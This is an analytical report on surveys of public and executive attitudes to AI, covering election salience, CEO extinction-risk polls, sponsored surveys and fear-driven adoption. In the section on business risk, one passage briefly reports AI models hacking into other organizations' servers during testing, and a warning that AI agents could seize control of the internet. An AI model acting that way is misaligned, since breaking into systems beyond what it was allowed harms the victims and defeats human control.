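Fear has not stopped people from using AI. The share of Americans who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who volunteered that they had never used it fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, Americans became more pessimistic about jobs and about AI's effect on their daily lives. In March, 80% were concerned about AI and only 27% had never used it, so at least half of Americans were both worried about AI and had used it.

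In Britain, 41% of the public were afraid of AI and 48% preferred to avoid it, but more people expected to use it in future (43%) than expected not to (26%).

Frequent use of AI doesn't seem to reduce the fear of job losses either. Annenberg compared people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month with people who had not used it. Both groups were about equally likely to expect it to be bad for jobs (57% and 58%). Heavy users did have a better opinion of AI in general. Of them, 29% thought it would be bad for the country, compared with 54% of non-users, though people who already liked AI may have used it more.

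People can use AI this much and still seriously fear it. One person who gives up a chatbot loses all of its benefits but barely reduces the danger to humanity, just as one person who gives up driving barely slows climate change. A frightened person can therefore reasonably use AI and also want the government to restrain everybody, and many people do seem to want that. In the King's College London survey, 66% favored close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, nevertheless summed up the results by saying that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI".

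A person may also fear future AI rather than today's. A current chatbot can help with a tax form without posing any threat to humanity, so using one is weak evidence of what a person expects from later systems. Fear of losing work can even be a reason to use AI, if people believe the slogan that a person who uses AI will replace them. Using AI is inconsistent with fearing it only if a person believes that their own use makes a real difference to the danger, or that taking part at all is wrong.

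### Did AI matter more by the November elections?

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 followed two months of alarming news about AI. That April, only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) had named AI or data centers among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, while 93% had named inflation and the cost of living.

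The staff were right on the narrowest measure, which is what drove people's votes. Brent Buchanan, who founded the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last, at 1%. About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). Before the vote, Gallup had also found the economy in the lead, along with healthcare and the war with Iran, as Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

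Looser questions gave a very different impression. Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Opponents of data centers also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

| Source | When | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights | June 2026 | AI as the biggest issue facing the country | 1% |
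| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | AI as one of two top issues | 6% |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | 8–12 October 2026 | AI among the most important issues for their vote | 35% |
| Gallup, in EconoTimes | 1–19 October 2026 | Data-center construction "extremely important" to their vote | 30% |
| Cygnal, in Mills | After the election | AI as what drove their vote | 1% |
| CBS News | Election exit polls | Data centers as a major factor | Over half |

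AI was the top issue for 1% in June and drove the votes of 1% in November, so there is no sign that it became the top issue for many people. The questions differed, however, and a small rise could have gone unnoticed. There is some evidence that AI grew as a lesser concern. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI was quickly becoming more important to voters and had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. But overtaking a minor issue doesn't take many people. In Echelon's poll, AI was ahead of abortion by 4% to 2% and behind the environment and climate change, at 6%.

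Opposition to data centers has grown more clearly. Annenberg found a 12-point rise, and Quinnipiac found that opposition to an AI data center in the respondent's community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. That 7-point rise is larger than the roughly 4.7 points that chance could explain if both Quinnipiac polls had March's margin of error of 3.3 points. The ballot results show that people also acted on their opposition by voting, although campaigners may have forced votes mainly in places where they expected to win.

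None of this shows that voters were acting on a fear of extinction. In March, Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data center for their reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The poll offered only those three reasons, so respondents could not say they opposed data centers because AI might destroy humanity.

Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters treat AI as a priority. Jain compared it to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but opinion collapsed only after it happened. The comparison is less reassuring for extinction, because it would be too late to react afterwards. A smaller AI disaster might have the same effect on opinion, but the resignations, warnings and hacking news of September 2026 evidently weren't enough to make AI a deciding issue for many voters.

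## Do business leaders think AI could destroy humanity?

Some do, but nobody has good figures on how many. The most commonly quoted figure, 42%, represents about 50 people who answered a question at the Yale CEO Summit, an online event, in June 2023. There is no known later poll of executives about extinction. Later surveys of business leaders have mostly covered risks to their companies. The most prominent warnings have come from the heads of the companies that build the most powerful AI.

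### Fifty people at an online event

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, the Yale professor whose institute ran the summit, gave the results to CNN first. Egan's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reports that 8% of the 119 chief executives said AI could destroy humanity in five years and 34% said in ten, and neither period has ended yet. The other 58% said that this could never happen and that they were "not worried". The respondents included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom.

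As CNN described them, the answer options didn't cover every view. An executive who thought AI might destroy humanity in 2050 had to choose between a date that was too early and "never". The "never" option also included not being worried, so it didn't suit someone who thought disaster was possible but too unlikely to worry about. We can't tell which answer people with either view gave.

The question was also about what *could* happen, so the 42% can't be compared with the 18% of Americans who told YouGov two months earlier that the human race was at least somewhat *likely* to end within ten years.

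The 9-point margin of error for a random sample of this size accounts only for chance. The guests who didn't answer create more uncertainty. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*, put attendance at 200 chief executives, so about 80 are missing from the results. The share of all guests who thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years could therefore be anywhere from 25%, if none of those 80 thought so, to 65%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is much wider than the margin of error, and it doesn't account for executives whom Yale didn't invite.

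The setting may also have made the executives more worried than they would have been on an ordinary working day. The summit's theme was AI, and it took place about two weeks after the *Statement on AI Risk* made headlines around the world. *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), a blog post by a guest at earlier summits, lists Sam Altman, who had signed the statement, among the participants.

### "Not worried", but not overstated either

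Yale also asked whether people were overstating AI's dangers and its opportunities. The table shows the results as CNN reported them. The numbers of people are approximate, based on all 119 executives answering every question.

| Subject | Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroying humanity | Could happen in five years | 8% | 10 |
| AI destroying humanity | Could happen in ten years | 34% | 40 |
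| AI destroying humanity | Could never happen, "not worried" | 58% | 69 |
| Potential catastrophe of AI | Overstated | 42% | 50 |
| Potential catastrophe of AI | Not overstated | 58% | 69 |
| Potential opportunity of AI | Overstated | 13% | 15 |
| Potential opportunity of AI | Not overstated | 87% | 104 |

Since 58% of the executives said they were not worried about AI destroying humanity and 58% said its potential for catastrophe was not overstated, at least 16% (58 + 58 − 100), or about 19 people, must have said both. The overlap was larger if any of the 50 executives who thought AI could destroy humanity also thought the danger was overstated.

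Those 19 people weren't necessarily contradicting themselves. "Catastrophe" could mean mass unemployment or a crippling cyberattack, and an executive could take both seriously while dismissing extinction. "Overstated" also depends on whose statements the executive had in mind. The question about catastrophe is a poor check on the 42% because people could answer it without thinking about extinction.

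CNN may also have described this question incorrectly. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reported that the executives split over whether AI could have catastrophic implications, with 42% saying yes and 58% saying no. If that account is correct, there is no puzzle, because the same 58% could have said no both times.

CNN's version is more likely to be right. Both outlets reported that the matching question about opportunity used the word "overstated", and a reporter could easily misread a 42% yes to "Is the catastrophe overstated?" as a yes to the catastrophe itself. The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* also reported that 42% called the risk overblown, but it repeated CNN's figures, so it doesn't confirm them. Only Yale's original questionnaire could settle which version is right.

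*True believers, profiteers, and curious creators* (Sonnenfeld, Romer and colleagues, 2023) reports that 71% of the chief executives in the same poll thought their businesses were investing too little in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% (71 + 42 − 100), or about 15 people, thought both that AI could destroy humanity within ten years and that their own company should spend more on it. Holding both views is reasonable for the head of a retail chain, whose budget has little effect on whether anyone builds a dangerous system, but harder to defend for the head of an AI company.

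### How Yale presented the result

Sonnenfeld supplied the figure and told CNN that the findings were "pretty dark and alarming". Yet two weeks later, he and his colleagues complained that the media had "seized upon these alarmist concerns" and ignored the executives' more nuanced views. They had a point about the nuance, since a majority of the executives had said that generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) would *not* be more transformative than earlier inventions such as the internet, the car and refrigeration.

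Yale's account of the summit, which Sonnenfeld and Tian published a week later, leaves out the extinction result. They wrote about investment banks automating research, Walmart forecasting demand and Amgen screening out unsuitable drug molecules. When Sonnenfeld and Tian asked the executives which part of their business AI could most transform, 31% chose customer service and 25% chose staffing. According to the blog post, extinction wasn't among the five main themes in the summit's official summary.

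The later Yale summits with available results also focused on other topics. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2024), in *200 top CEOs reveal how AI is already transforming their sectors*, concentrated on practical uses, from restaurant robots to supermarket checkouts. Ma (2025), in *Behind closed doors, a majority of CEOs admit they won’t boost U.S. investment*, reported that 62% of executives asked at a closed-door Yale gathering in September 2025 said they did not plan to invest more in American manufacturing and infrastructure. The informal 2023 poll is therefore still the main evidence on what executives think about extinction. It is more than three years old, and opinion could have moved in either direction since.

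### What executives now call AI risks

Cybersecurity was the risk executives cited most often when the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 400 chief executives of large American companies for its 2026 outlook. *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 85% expected cybercrime and weak security to affect their organization's prosperity over the next three years, a larger share than for inflation, geopolitics or the pace of technological change. In addition, 56% called cybersecurity a challenge in rolling out AI, more than cited ethics, data readiness or cost.

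AI was a large part of the reason the executives were spending more on security. 78% cited targeted attacks and AI-powered social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information), 76% cited malware or phishing created with the help of AI, and 73% cited the data and privacy risks of using AI agents.

EY (2026), another accounting and consulting firm, surveyed senior AI executives and highlighted similar dangers: reputational damage, cybersecurity and "shadow AI", or employees using AI tools without their company's approval. In a smaller poll by KPMG (2026), 60% of chief executives said "the pace of AI innovation and risk management" was the top factor affecting their organization's prosperity. They could have chosen that answer out of either excitement or fear about AI.

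KPMG's survey doesn't show that executives have stopped worrying about extinction, because it asked about each organization's prosperity over three years. An executive convinced that AI would kill everyone in 2035 had no way to say so. These surveys are also sponsored. Tim Walsh, who runs KPMG in the United States, told Fortune that replacing old and insecure computer systems was "a multi-billion dollar business opportunity" for the firm. KPMG therefore has a reason to publicize fear of cyberattacks, although the attacks may be as common as its clients believe.

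In the survey, 53% of the chief executives planned to cut jobs in some areas because of AI, up from 35% a year earlier, but 89% expected to employ more people overall within three years. When Fortune asked Walsh about the executives' mixture of cutting, retraining and hiring, he replied, "You've got to discount the percentages", though he agreed with the general direction.

Cybersecurity and loss of control also overlap more than they appear to in the surveys. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its AI models had hacked into three other organizations during testing. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own system had hacked into Hugging Face's servers. A company's head of security would call these incidents a cyber risk, while people who fear that AI will escape human control would see them as small, early examples of that happening. However, the Associated Press reported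 that people had disabled some of the safeguards in both cases. An executive who names cybersecurity may therefore be worried about the same systems as someone who fears extinction, but expect much less damage from them.

### The companies that warn and build

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have been far more explicit than the executives in these surveys. Taylor recalled Altman saying in an interview early in 2023 that the bad outcome for AI was "lights-out for all of us". The Associated Press reported that Dario Amodei warned on 12 September 2026 that, without more work on safeguards, large groups of AI agents could seize control of the internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months. That weekend, Altman called for companies to coordinate on safety without waiting for legislation. He wrote that development shouldn't stop, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be".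 Later that month, both men urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*).

Amodei and Altman say that AI may not be safe, but their companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have gone on competing to build stronger systems. This is at odds with the reason Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave in 2023 for not worrying: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

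They can defend this by pointing to their competitors. Suppose two companies both believe that racing is dangerous. The danger falls for everyone if both slow down, but if only one does, the other builds the dangerous system anyway, and the cautious company loses customers without making the world much safer. So each may keep racing while sincerely wishing that both would stop. The plan Amodei published fits this reasoning. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the plan's limits depend on coordination across the industry rather than on Anthropic acting alone. Altman suggested that the leading companies were already discussing collective action.

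At these two companies, the same people fear both falling behind and AI destroying humanity, and the first fear gives them a reason not to act alone on the second. A weakness of this defence is that every company in a race can use it, including those in the lead. When a leading company speeds up, it gives all the others a reason to do the same.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Another explanation, according to critics, is that alarm about AI is good for business. Sonnenfeld and his colleagues argued in 2023 that talk of extinction was an effective way to generate hype about AI's potential and so attract investment. At that year's summit, the technology investor Roger McNamee complained that AI companies with poor finances needed an unprecedented amount of "hoopla" to convince businesses that the technology was inevitable. Two days after Amodei's warning, Lennard (2026) made a similar criticism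 in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writing that technology executives were getting "incredibly rich" while the public argued about apocalypse.

There is good evidence that alarm about AI attracts attention, but it is less clear that it attracts money. Sonnenfeld and his colleagues saw the 42% figure get far more coverage than their own guide to how companies were using AI. They reported that investors put more into generative AI start-ups in the first five months of 2023 than in all previous years combined, but ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and the popularity of a new product could explain the boom without predictions of doom. They also described students raising millions of dollars with little more than a concept, which looks like ordinary hype about profits.

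A company could plausibly expect to profit from either warning about AI or dismissing the danger. Warnings of catastrophe may impress investors, but they also give governments a reason to regulate and customers a reason to hesitate. Meta was developing AI in 2023 when its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was calling the danger ridiculous.

Many of the people warning about AI aren't selling anything, which is the best reply to the charge that the warnings are marketing. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the risks. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon and another former Anthropic safety researcher made their concerns public days before Amodei published his plan. Coxon accused the company of gambling with people's lives, which is hard to explain as advertising. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI safety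 researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covered a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the danger to sell products. It does less to show that any particular chief executive is sincere, because an executive can exploit a fear that other people honestly hold. Quitting a job, as Coxon did, is better evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay, though Umoh notes that people who leave after years of taking part may also want to clear their own names. The equivalent for a company would be to slow down alone and lose business. But a company that sincerely expected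 its rivals to carry on might also refuse, so its refusal wouldn't prove that the warnings were marketing.

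## Does fear of falling behind drive companies to adopt AI?

Many chief executives say that fear of falling behind drives companies to adopt AI, at least partly. But when asked to choose one description of how they feel about investing in AI, far more choose confidence that it will pay off than pressure to keep up. Both results come from executives describing their own motives, so they are better evidence that the fear is common than of how much spending it causes.

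### What IBM's 64% measures

IBM (2025) and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. Sixty-four percent acknowledged that "the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies" before they clearly understand what those technologies are worth to the company.

This statement is easy to agree with because it refers only to "some technologies". It isn't limited to AI and doesn't specify how much money is involved, so a chief executive who had once bought a single system too early could agree with it. In the same survey, only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology, and 65% said their organization was favoring uses of AI based on return on investment. At least 29% (64 + 65 − 100) must have said both that fear drove some of their investment and that returns guided their choice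 of AI projects. Those answers are consistent if they had different purchases in mind.

IBM repeated the survey in early 2026, but neither the full report, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), nor the press release from IBM (2026) gives a new worldwide figure for this question. CRN Asia's *APAC CEOs outpace global peers in AI confidence, IBM study reveals* reports a share of 76% in the Asia-Pacific region, and The Manila Times' *PH firms rush AI spending over fear of falling behind* (2026) reports 73% in the Philippines. These figures don't establish a rise from the earlier 64%, because executives in the region are keener on AI than average. For example, 72% of them were comfortable basing major strategic decisions on AI's input, compared with 64% worldwide.

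Much of the early spending on AI appears to have returned less than expected. In IBM's 2025 figures, chief executives reported that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years and that 16% had spread across the whole company. Half said the pace of investment had left them with disconnected, piecemeal technology.

In 2024, nearly half expected AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026, but in 2026 only 10% said it was. According to Business Today (2026), 53% were still piloting and experimenting, and 30% were mainly seeking efficiency and savings. This drop exaggerates the disappointment because the 2024 forecast was about generative AI, while the 2026 answers were about AI agents, which are newer. IBM also labeled the chart "primary objective of AI investments", which describes the purpose of the spending rather than its results.

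We would expect poor returns if companies bought AI before they understood its value, but we would also expect them in the early years of almost any new technology. Poor returns therefore don't show that companies bought AI out of fear.

### When executives have to choose one answer

The consulting firm BCG surveyed 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives, for *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026). BCG asked the chief executives which of several statements best reflected how they felt about investing in AI. The choices included "Confident that AI will pay off" and "Pressured to act or risk falling behind".

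| Region | Confident AI will pay off | Pressured to act or risk falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| United States | 52% | 23% |
| Europe (France, Germany, Italy, Spain) | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

Confidence was more common than pressure among chief executives everywhere, including the United Kingdom, although BCG's heading for these figures was "CEOs in Asia express confidence, while those in the West feel pressure". Japan doesn't fit the heading either, because its chief executives were among the most confident but felt about as much pressure as Europe's.

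BCG doesn't give the number of chief executives in each region. If each had about 90, the average, chance could easily explain the 3-point gap between Britain and the United States but could not plausibly explain the 23-point gap between Britain and India. Part of that larger gap may still come from differences in how willing executives are to admit feeling pressured.

In IBM's survey, 76% of chief executives in Asia-Pacific say that fear of falling behind drives some of their investment, but in BCG's, only 3% in India and 8% in Greater China say they feel pressured. The difference in the questions probably explains the gap. IBM's respondents could agree with the statement about fear and still be confident about AI, while BCG's could say they felt pressured only by choosing that over calling themselves confident. A chief executive who believes in AI, but who bought one system in a hurry because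 a rival had it, would count as fearful in IBM's survey and confident in BCG's. Together, the surveys suggest that fear is a common reason for some spending but much less often the main one.

Companies also told BCG that they planned to spend about 1.7% of their revenue on AI in 2026, up from 0.8% in 2025, and 94% said they would not pull back even if the spending didn't produce the financial results they wanted within 12 months. This could reflect panic or a plan that allows more than a year for results. The most common answer, from 70%, was to keep investing while making strategic changes.

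### Chief executives' own jobs

Executives may fear for their own jobs as well as for their companies. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems, hired The Harris Poll to survey chief executives about this in 2025 and 2026. The *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025) covers 504 chief executives of large companies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, 74% of whom said they could lose their jobs within two years if they failed to deliver measurable business gains from AI. In 2026, 80% of 900 chief executives in eight countries said their jobs would be at risk by the end of the year.

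Dataiku's press release *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) twice gives the figure as 80% in its text and doesn't explain the 78% in its headline. The better figure is 80%, which also appears in *Beyond Adoption*, a summary of the underlying report on the marketing blog Agile Brand Guide. The release gives both 62% and 67% for the share of chief executives under pressure from their boards to show results from AI. The blog's summary gives 62%.

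The rise from 74% to 80% may not be real, because Dataiku added four countries to its survey (the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore). A comparison within one country is fairer. In the United States, the share was 79% in 2025 (Mollman, 2025, *The vast majority of CEOs are fearful of losing their jobs*) and 81% in 2026. Dataiku interviewed only 201 Americans in 2025, so chance could easily explain the two-point difference.

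When BCG asked chief executives whether their job stability depended on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026, half said it did, a much lower figure. Neither question is purely about falling behind, because a chief executive who spends heavily on AI and gets nothing for it has also failed to deliver measurable gains.

### Why most companies can truthfully say a competitor is ahead

In Dataiku's 2025 survey, 54% of chief executives said that a competitor had already deployed a superior AI strategy. It sounds as if most companies believe they are losing, which may seem impossible, since they can't all be behind. But nearly every company is behind *somebody*. If an industry has $n$ companies and we could rank their AI strategies from best to worst, every company except the leader would have at least one competitor ahead of it. The share that could truthfully say so is

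$$1-\frac{1}{n}$$

or 80% in an industry of five companies and 90% in an industry of ten. By that standard 54% is low. Ties between companies would bring the expected share down, and executives often can't see what their rivals are doing, but chief executives may well be underrating the competition.

It would be stranger if most companies said they were behind *most* of their competitors, because at most half of them can be. In an industry of eleven, only the bottom five (45%) are behind more than half of their ten rivals. In 2026 Dataiku wrote that 56% of chief executives admitted "their competitors have stronger AI strategies", which could mean one competitor or most of them.

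The same logic applies to Dataiku's finding that 70% of chief executives in 2025 expected at least one of their peers to lose their job by the end of the year because of a failed AI strategy or an AI crisis. There are thousands of large companies, so even an executive who felt entirely safe could reasonably predict one such dismissal.

These figures can frighten a board that reads them quickly. "Most companies have a competitor with better AI" would be true even in an industry where every company was adopting AI slowly, and it doesn't show how far behind companies are or whether they lose customers as a result.

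### AI as a risk to the industry

The Conference Board, a nonpartisan think tank outside the AI business, runs the quarterly survey *US CEO Confidence* with the Business Council, an association of chief executives. In early February 2026, 60% of 142 chief executives named "AI or new technology" as a top concern, according to Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026). AI topped the list for the first time since the Conference Board began asking about it in 2024. The previous quarter, it came third with 53%, behind geopolitical risk and cybersecurity. The 7-point rise could be due to chance because the samples are small.

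The 60% figure doesn't measure how many executives fear falling behind, because the question was about risks to their industries, as CIO Dive reported. An executive might choose AI because rivals are ahead, because AI could make the whole industry's products obsolete, or because investors are nervous. Axios described a stock market in which share prices could fall after a viral report or an announcement by a former karaoke company that had moved into trucking.

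Over the same quarter, the share of chief executives planning to increase capital spending rose from 22% to 35%. CIO Dive presented this as a response to the challenges from AI. But confidence also rose, and confident executives generally invest more. In Albany CEO's *CEO Confidence Rose Significantly in Q1* (2026), Roger Ferguson of the Business Council mentioned the firmer investment plans alongside the rebound in confidence.

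Optimism about the economy can't be the whole reason for companies' spending plans. Georgia CEO's *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2* (2026) reports that the confidence index fell from 59 to 47 in May, where anything below 50 means more negative answers than positive ones. Yet 37% of chief executives still planned to raise capital spending, according to Constellation Research's *CEO confidence tanks in Q2, but capex plans steady*, and AI and geopolitics remained the top risks.

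Companies may have felt unable to stop investing in AI while their rivals continued. However, capital spending also covers factories and vehicles, and companies rarely cancel large projects because of one bad quarter. In the same survey, 56% of executives expected AI to affect their industry moderately, not transform it, so most did not see AI as a matter of survival. PYMNTS's *The Conference Board* (2026) reported in August that executives' general mood had improved again by the third quarter.

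### Who pays for the surveys

IBM, BCG and Dataiku sell AI products or advice on AI, and IBM and BCG have used their surveys to urge companies to hurry. In the foreword to IBM's 2025 study, the company's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote that leaders who weren't using AI were "making a conscious business decision not to compete". The 2026 foreword describes AI as a moment that "rewards decisiveness and penalizes hesitation". BCG ended its survey report by advising chief executives to make AI their key priority and invest in it at scale.

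A sponsor can choose the questions and which results to publicize. It can also write that executives "admit" something when they only agreed with it, or interpret weak results generously. The World Economic Forum's *Reinvention in a fragmenting world* (2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm PwC in which most chief executives reported no meaningful revenue gains or cost reductions from AI. About 30% reported extra revenue, which the article called early proof that companies integrating AI were "pulling ahead".

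Sponsors of research on AI can benefit from bad news about it, so their reports don't deserve more trust when the findings are negative. IBM's consultants help companies whose AI projects have disappointed, so a low success rate is useful to IBM. Dataiku's product works with AI from many suppliers and helps companies supervise it. Its 2026 release emphasizes dependence on too few suppliers and weak oversight, the problems its product is meant to solve.

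The surveys also mainly cover large companies. The organizations in IBM's 2026 sample had a median annual revenue or budget of $5.8 billion, and Dataiku's 2026 respondents all worked for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Small businesses may feel different pressures.

### Fear of moving too fast

Executives also fear adopting AI badly, which counteracts the fear of falling behind. In a 2026 Dataiku survey, 65% of chief executives said they worried more about over-investing in AI amid intense competition between suppliers with no clear leader, while 35% worried more about under-investing as they waited for clear winners. Dataiku interpreted this as a fear of committing too early and getting locked into contracts with the wrong supplier. This is reasonable, but the choice it described was between investing too much and too little.

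Dataiku added that for the previous two years the dominant fear had been "move fast or fall behind". It gave no earlier result for the same question, so we can't tell whether opinion has changed. In the Vistra survey, executives saw falling behind as a greater threat than adopting AI too quickly. This seems to conflict with Dataiku's result, but the two surveys offered different alternatives. An executive can want to start using AI soon and still worry about paying the wrong supplier too much for it.

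Some companies have slowed or delayed their use of AI out of caution. *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker) reports that 60% of chief executives in BCG's survey had deliberately slowed the introduction of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. In Dataiku's survey, 51% had delayed AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation, compared with 37% a year earlier in a smaller group of countries. In Conference Board data reported by HR Dive (2026), 38% of American chief executives expected AI to have a negative effect on their companies in 2026.

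BCG's classification of chief executives is weaker evidence of caution than it appears. BCG described about 70% of them as "Pragmatists", who invest only when they see evident value and low risk. Taken literally, this would be hard to reconcile with IBM's 64%. But BCG sorted the executives by AI's share of their investment, the share of staff trained, hours spent learning about AI, state of mind and confidence. None of these measures whether a chief executive waited for evidence before buying.

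A company can be both hasty and cautious about AI. According to Mollman, Dataiku's chief executive, Florian Douetteau, told an audience in 2025 that business leaders feared being replaced by someone more committed to AI if they went too slowly and being called irresponsible if they went too fast. A company might start a project because it fears a rival, then keep it in the pilot stage because it fears an expensive mistake. That would be consistent with IBM's survey, in which 53% of chief executives were still experimenting.

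### How fear could turn into spending

Long before ChatGPT, psychologists and sociologists had suggested several ways in which a worry about competitors could lead to a purchase.

*Loss aversion* is people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that people typically weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Suppose an AI project costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of being worth $1.5 million to a company. If a salesperson presents the $1.5 million as extra profit, the project is worth $750,000 on average, which is less than it costs, and a sensible manager refuses. Now suppose the salesperson presents the same $1.5 million as existing business, which the company has a 50% chance of losing to a rival unless it buys. A loss-averse manager gives this a weight of

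$$0.5\times 1.5\times 2.25\approx 1.7$$

million dollars, and buys. The project's financial value is the same in both cases, but the manager is now comparing it with a different starting point.

This only works if the manager thinks of the $1 million as ordinary spending. If wasting it would also feel like a loss, its weight rises to $2.25 million and the manager refuses again. Loss aversion can therefore make companies hurry or hesitate, depending on whether they are more afraid of falling behind or of over-investing.

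Companies may also adopt AI because they are imitating others. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations unsure of what works tend to copy others that seem successful. AI involves this kind of uncertainty. According to the IBM Institute for Business Value, nearly 80% of executives expect AI to bring in significant revenue by 2030, but only 24% know where that revenue will come from.

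A company may see a rival announce an AI project, assume that the rival knows something it doesn't, and start a project of its own. This can be sensible, because the rival may know more. But a third company may then count the two adopters as independent evidence, even though one copied the other. A whole industry can adopt a technology this way based on one company's guess.

In *Management Fashion* (1996), the management scholar Eric Abrahamson argued that consultants, business schools and the business press compete to identify the next important technique, and that managers adopt it partly to look rational and up to date. Surveys by consulting firms can contribute to this. A firm reports that executives fear falling behind, newspapers repeat it, and other executives read that their rivals are hurrying.

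In Dataiku's 2025 results, chief executives suspected that 35% of AI initiatives were "AI washing", designed more for appearance than for business results, which hints that some companies are following a fashion. Executives can also benefit personally from following one. Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein found in *What Bandwagons Bring* (2000) that large American companies associated with popular management techniques did not perform better financially, but had better reputations and paid their chief executives more. They studied techniques such as teamwork and quality programs, so their findings are only an analogy for AI.

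Boards and investors can also press companies more directly. In 2025, 83% of the chief executives Dataiku surveyed said AI affected investor confidence. According to Apotheker, more than half of the executives below chief executive in BCG's survey thought the chief executive or the board should resign if an inadequate AI strategy cost the company market share.

Chief executives then pass the pressure on to their technology leaders. In a June 2026 survey by IBM (2026), 80% of technology leaders said their chief executive had ordered an AI transformation, but only 11% felt fully ready for the number of AI agents they expected to deploy over the next year. Dataiku's *7 career making AI decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026) reports that 85% of chief information officers expected their pay to depend on measurable results from AI, and that 74% regretted at least one major choice of AI supplier or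 platform in the past 18 months.

The safest choice for an executive may not be the best one for the company. A chief executive who buys AI along with everyone else and gains nothing can blame the technology, but one who holds back and loses customers to a rival has no such excuse. Executives therefore have a reason to invest even when they doubt that AI will pay off. This incentive should weaken as boards begin to ask for measurable results, because chief executives can then lose their jobs for wasting money on AI as well as for neglecting it.

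### Does talk of competition change what companies do?

Executives' answers are consistent with all these explanations, but they can't show that a message about competition causes a company to adopt AI. IBM, BCG and Dataiku asked executives about their attitudes but did not experimentally vary what the executives heard about their rivals. An executive may blame competition for a purchase that turned out badly, or claim confidence because leaders are expected to have it. Even an honest executive may not know what the company would have done if its rivals had ignored AI.

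A proper test would randomly split companies into two groups, giving the first information about AI's benefits and the second the same information plus news of what their competitors were doing. If the second group bought more AI than the first over the following year, the news about competitors would be the likely cause.

A weaker test is to check company records to see whether firms adopt AI soon after a close rival does. But rivals face the same falling prices and customer demands, so they might adopt AI at about the same time even if they paid no attention to each other.

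Experiments outside business show that framing can have a large effect on people's choices. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When they described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the program with a certain outcome, compared with 22% when they described the same results as deaths. But the participants were making a single imaginary choice. A large company usually takes months over a major purchase and has a finance department to challenge the sales pitch, which may weaken the effect. Discussion could instead strengthen it if everyone involved in the decision has heard the same warning about competitors.

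BCG's data come closest to linking executives' feelings to their companies' spending. The chief executives BCG described as "anxious or conflicted", about 15% of the total, put around a quarter of their transformation budgets into AI. The most confident group, also about 15%, put in 73%. This is the reverse of what we would expect if fear were the main driver of AI budgets.

This doesn't rule out an effect of fear. Anxiety about AI is broader than fear of falling behind, and executives may grow more confident after committing the money. BCG also reported that pressure to deliver was greatest in the group that spent the most. Still, given this pattern, fear alone is unlikely to explain the largest AI budgets. More plausibly, fear leads companies to start projects they would otherwise have postponed, as most of the chief executives IBM surveyed acknowledged doing with some technologies.

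## Do companies that are slow to adopt AI lose out?

Most slow adopters have not yet lost much that anyone can measure. About nine in ten executives say AI has made no difference to their company's productivity, and studies that compare adopters with similar non-adopters find modest or mixed effects. A few companies have lost most of their business to AI, but the best-known of them, Chegg, was quick to adopt it.

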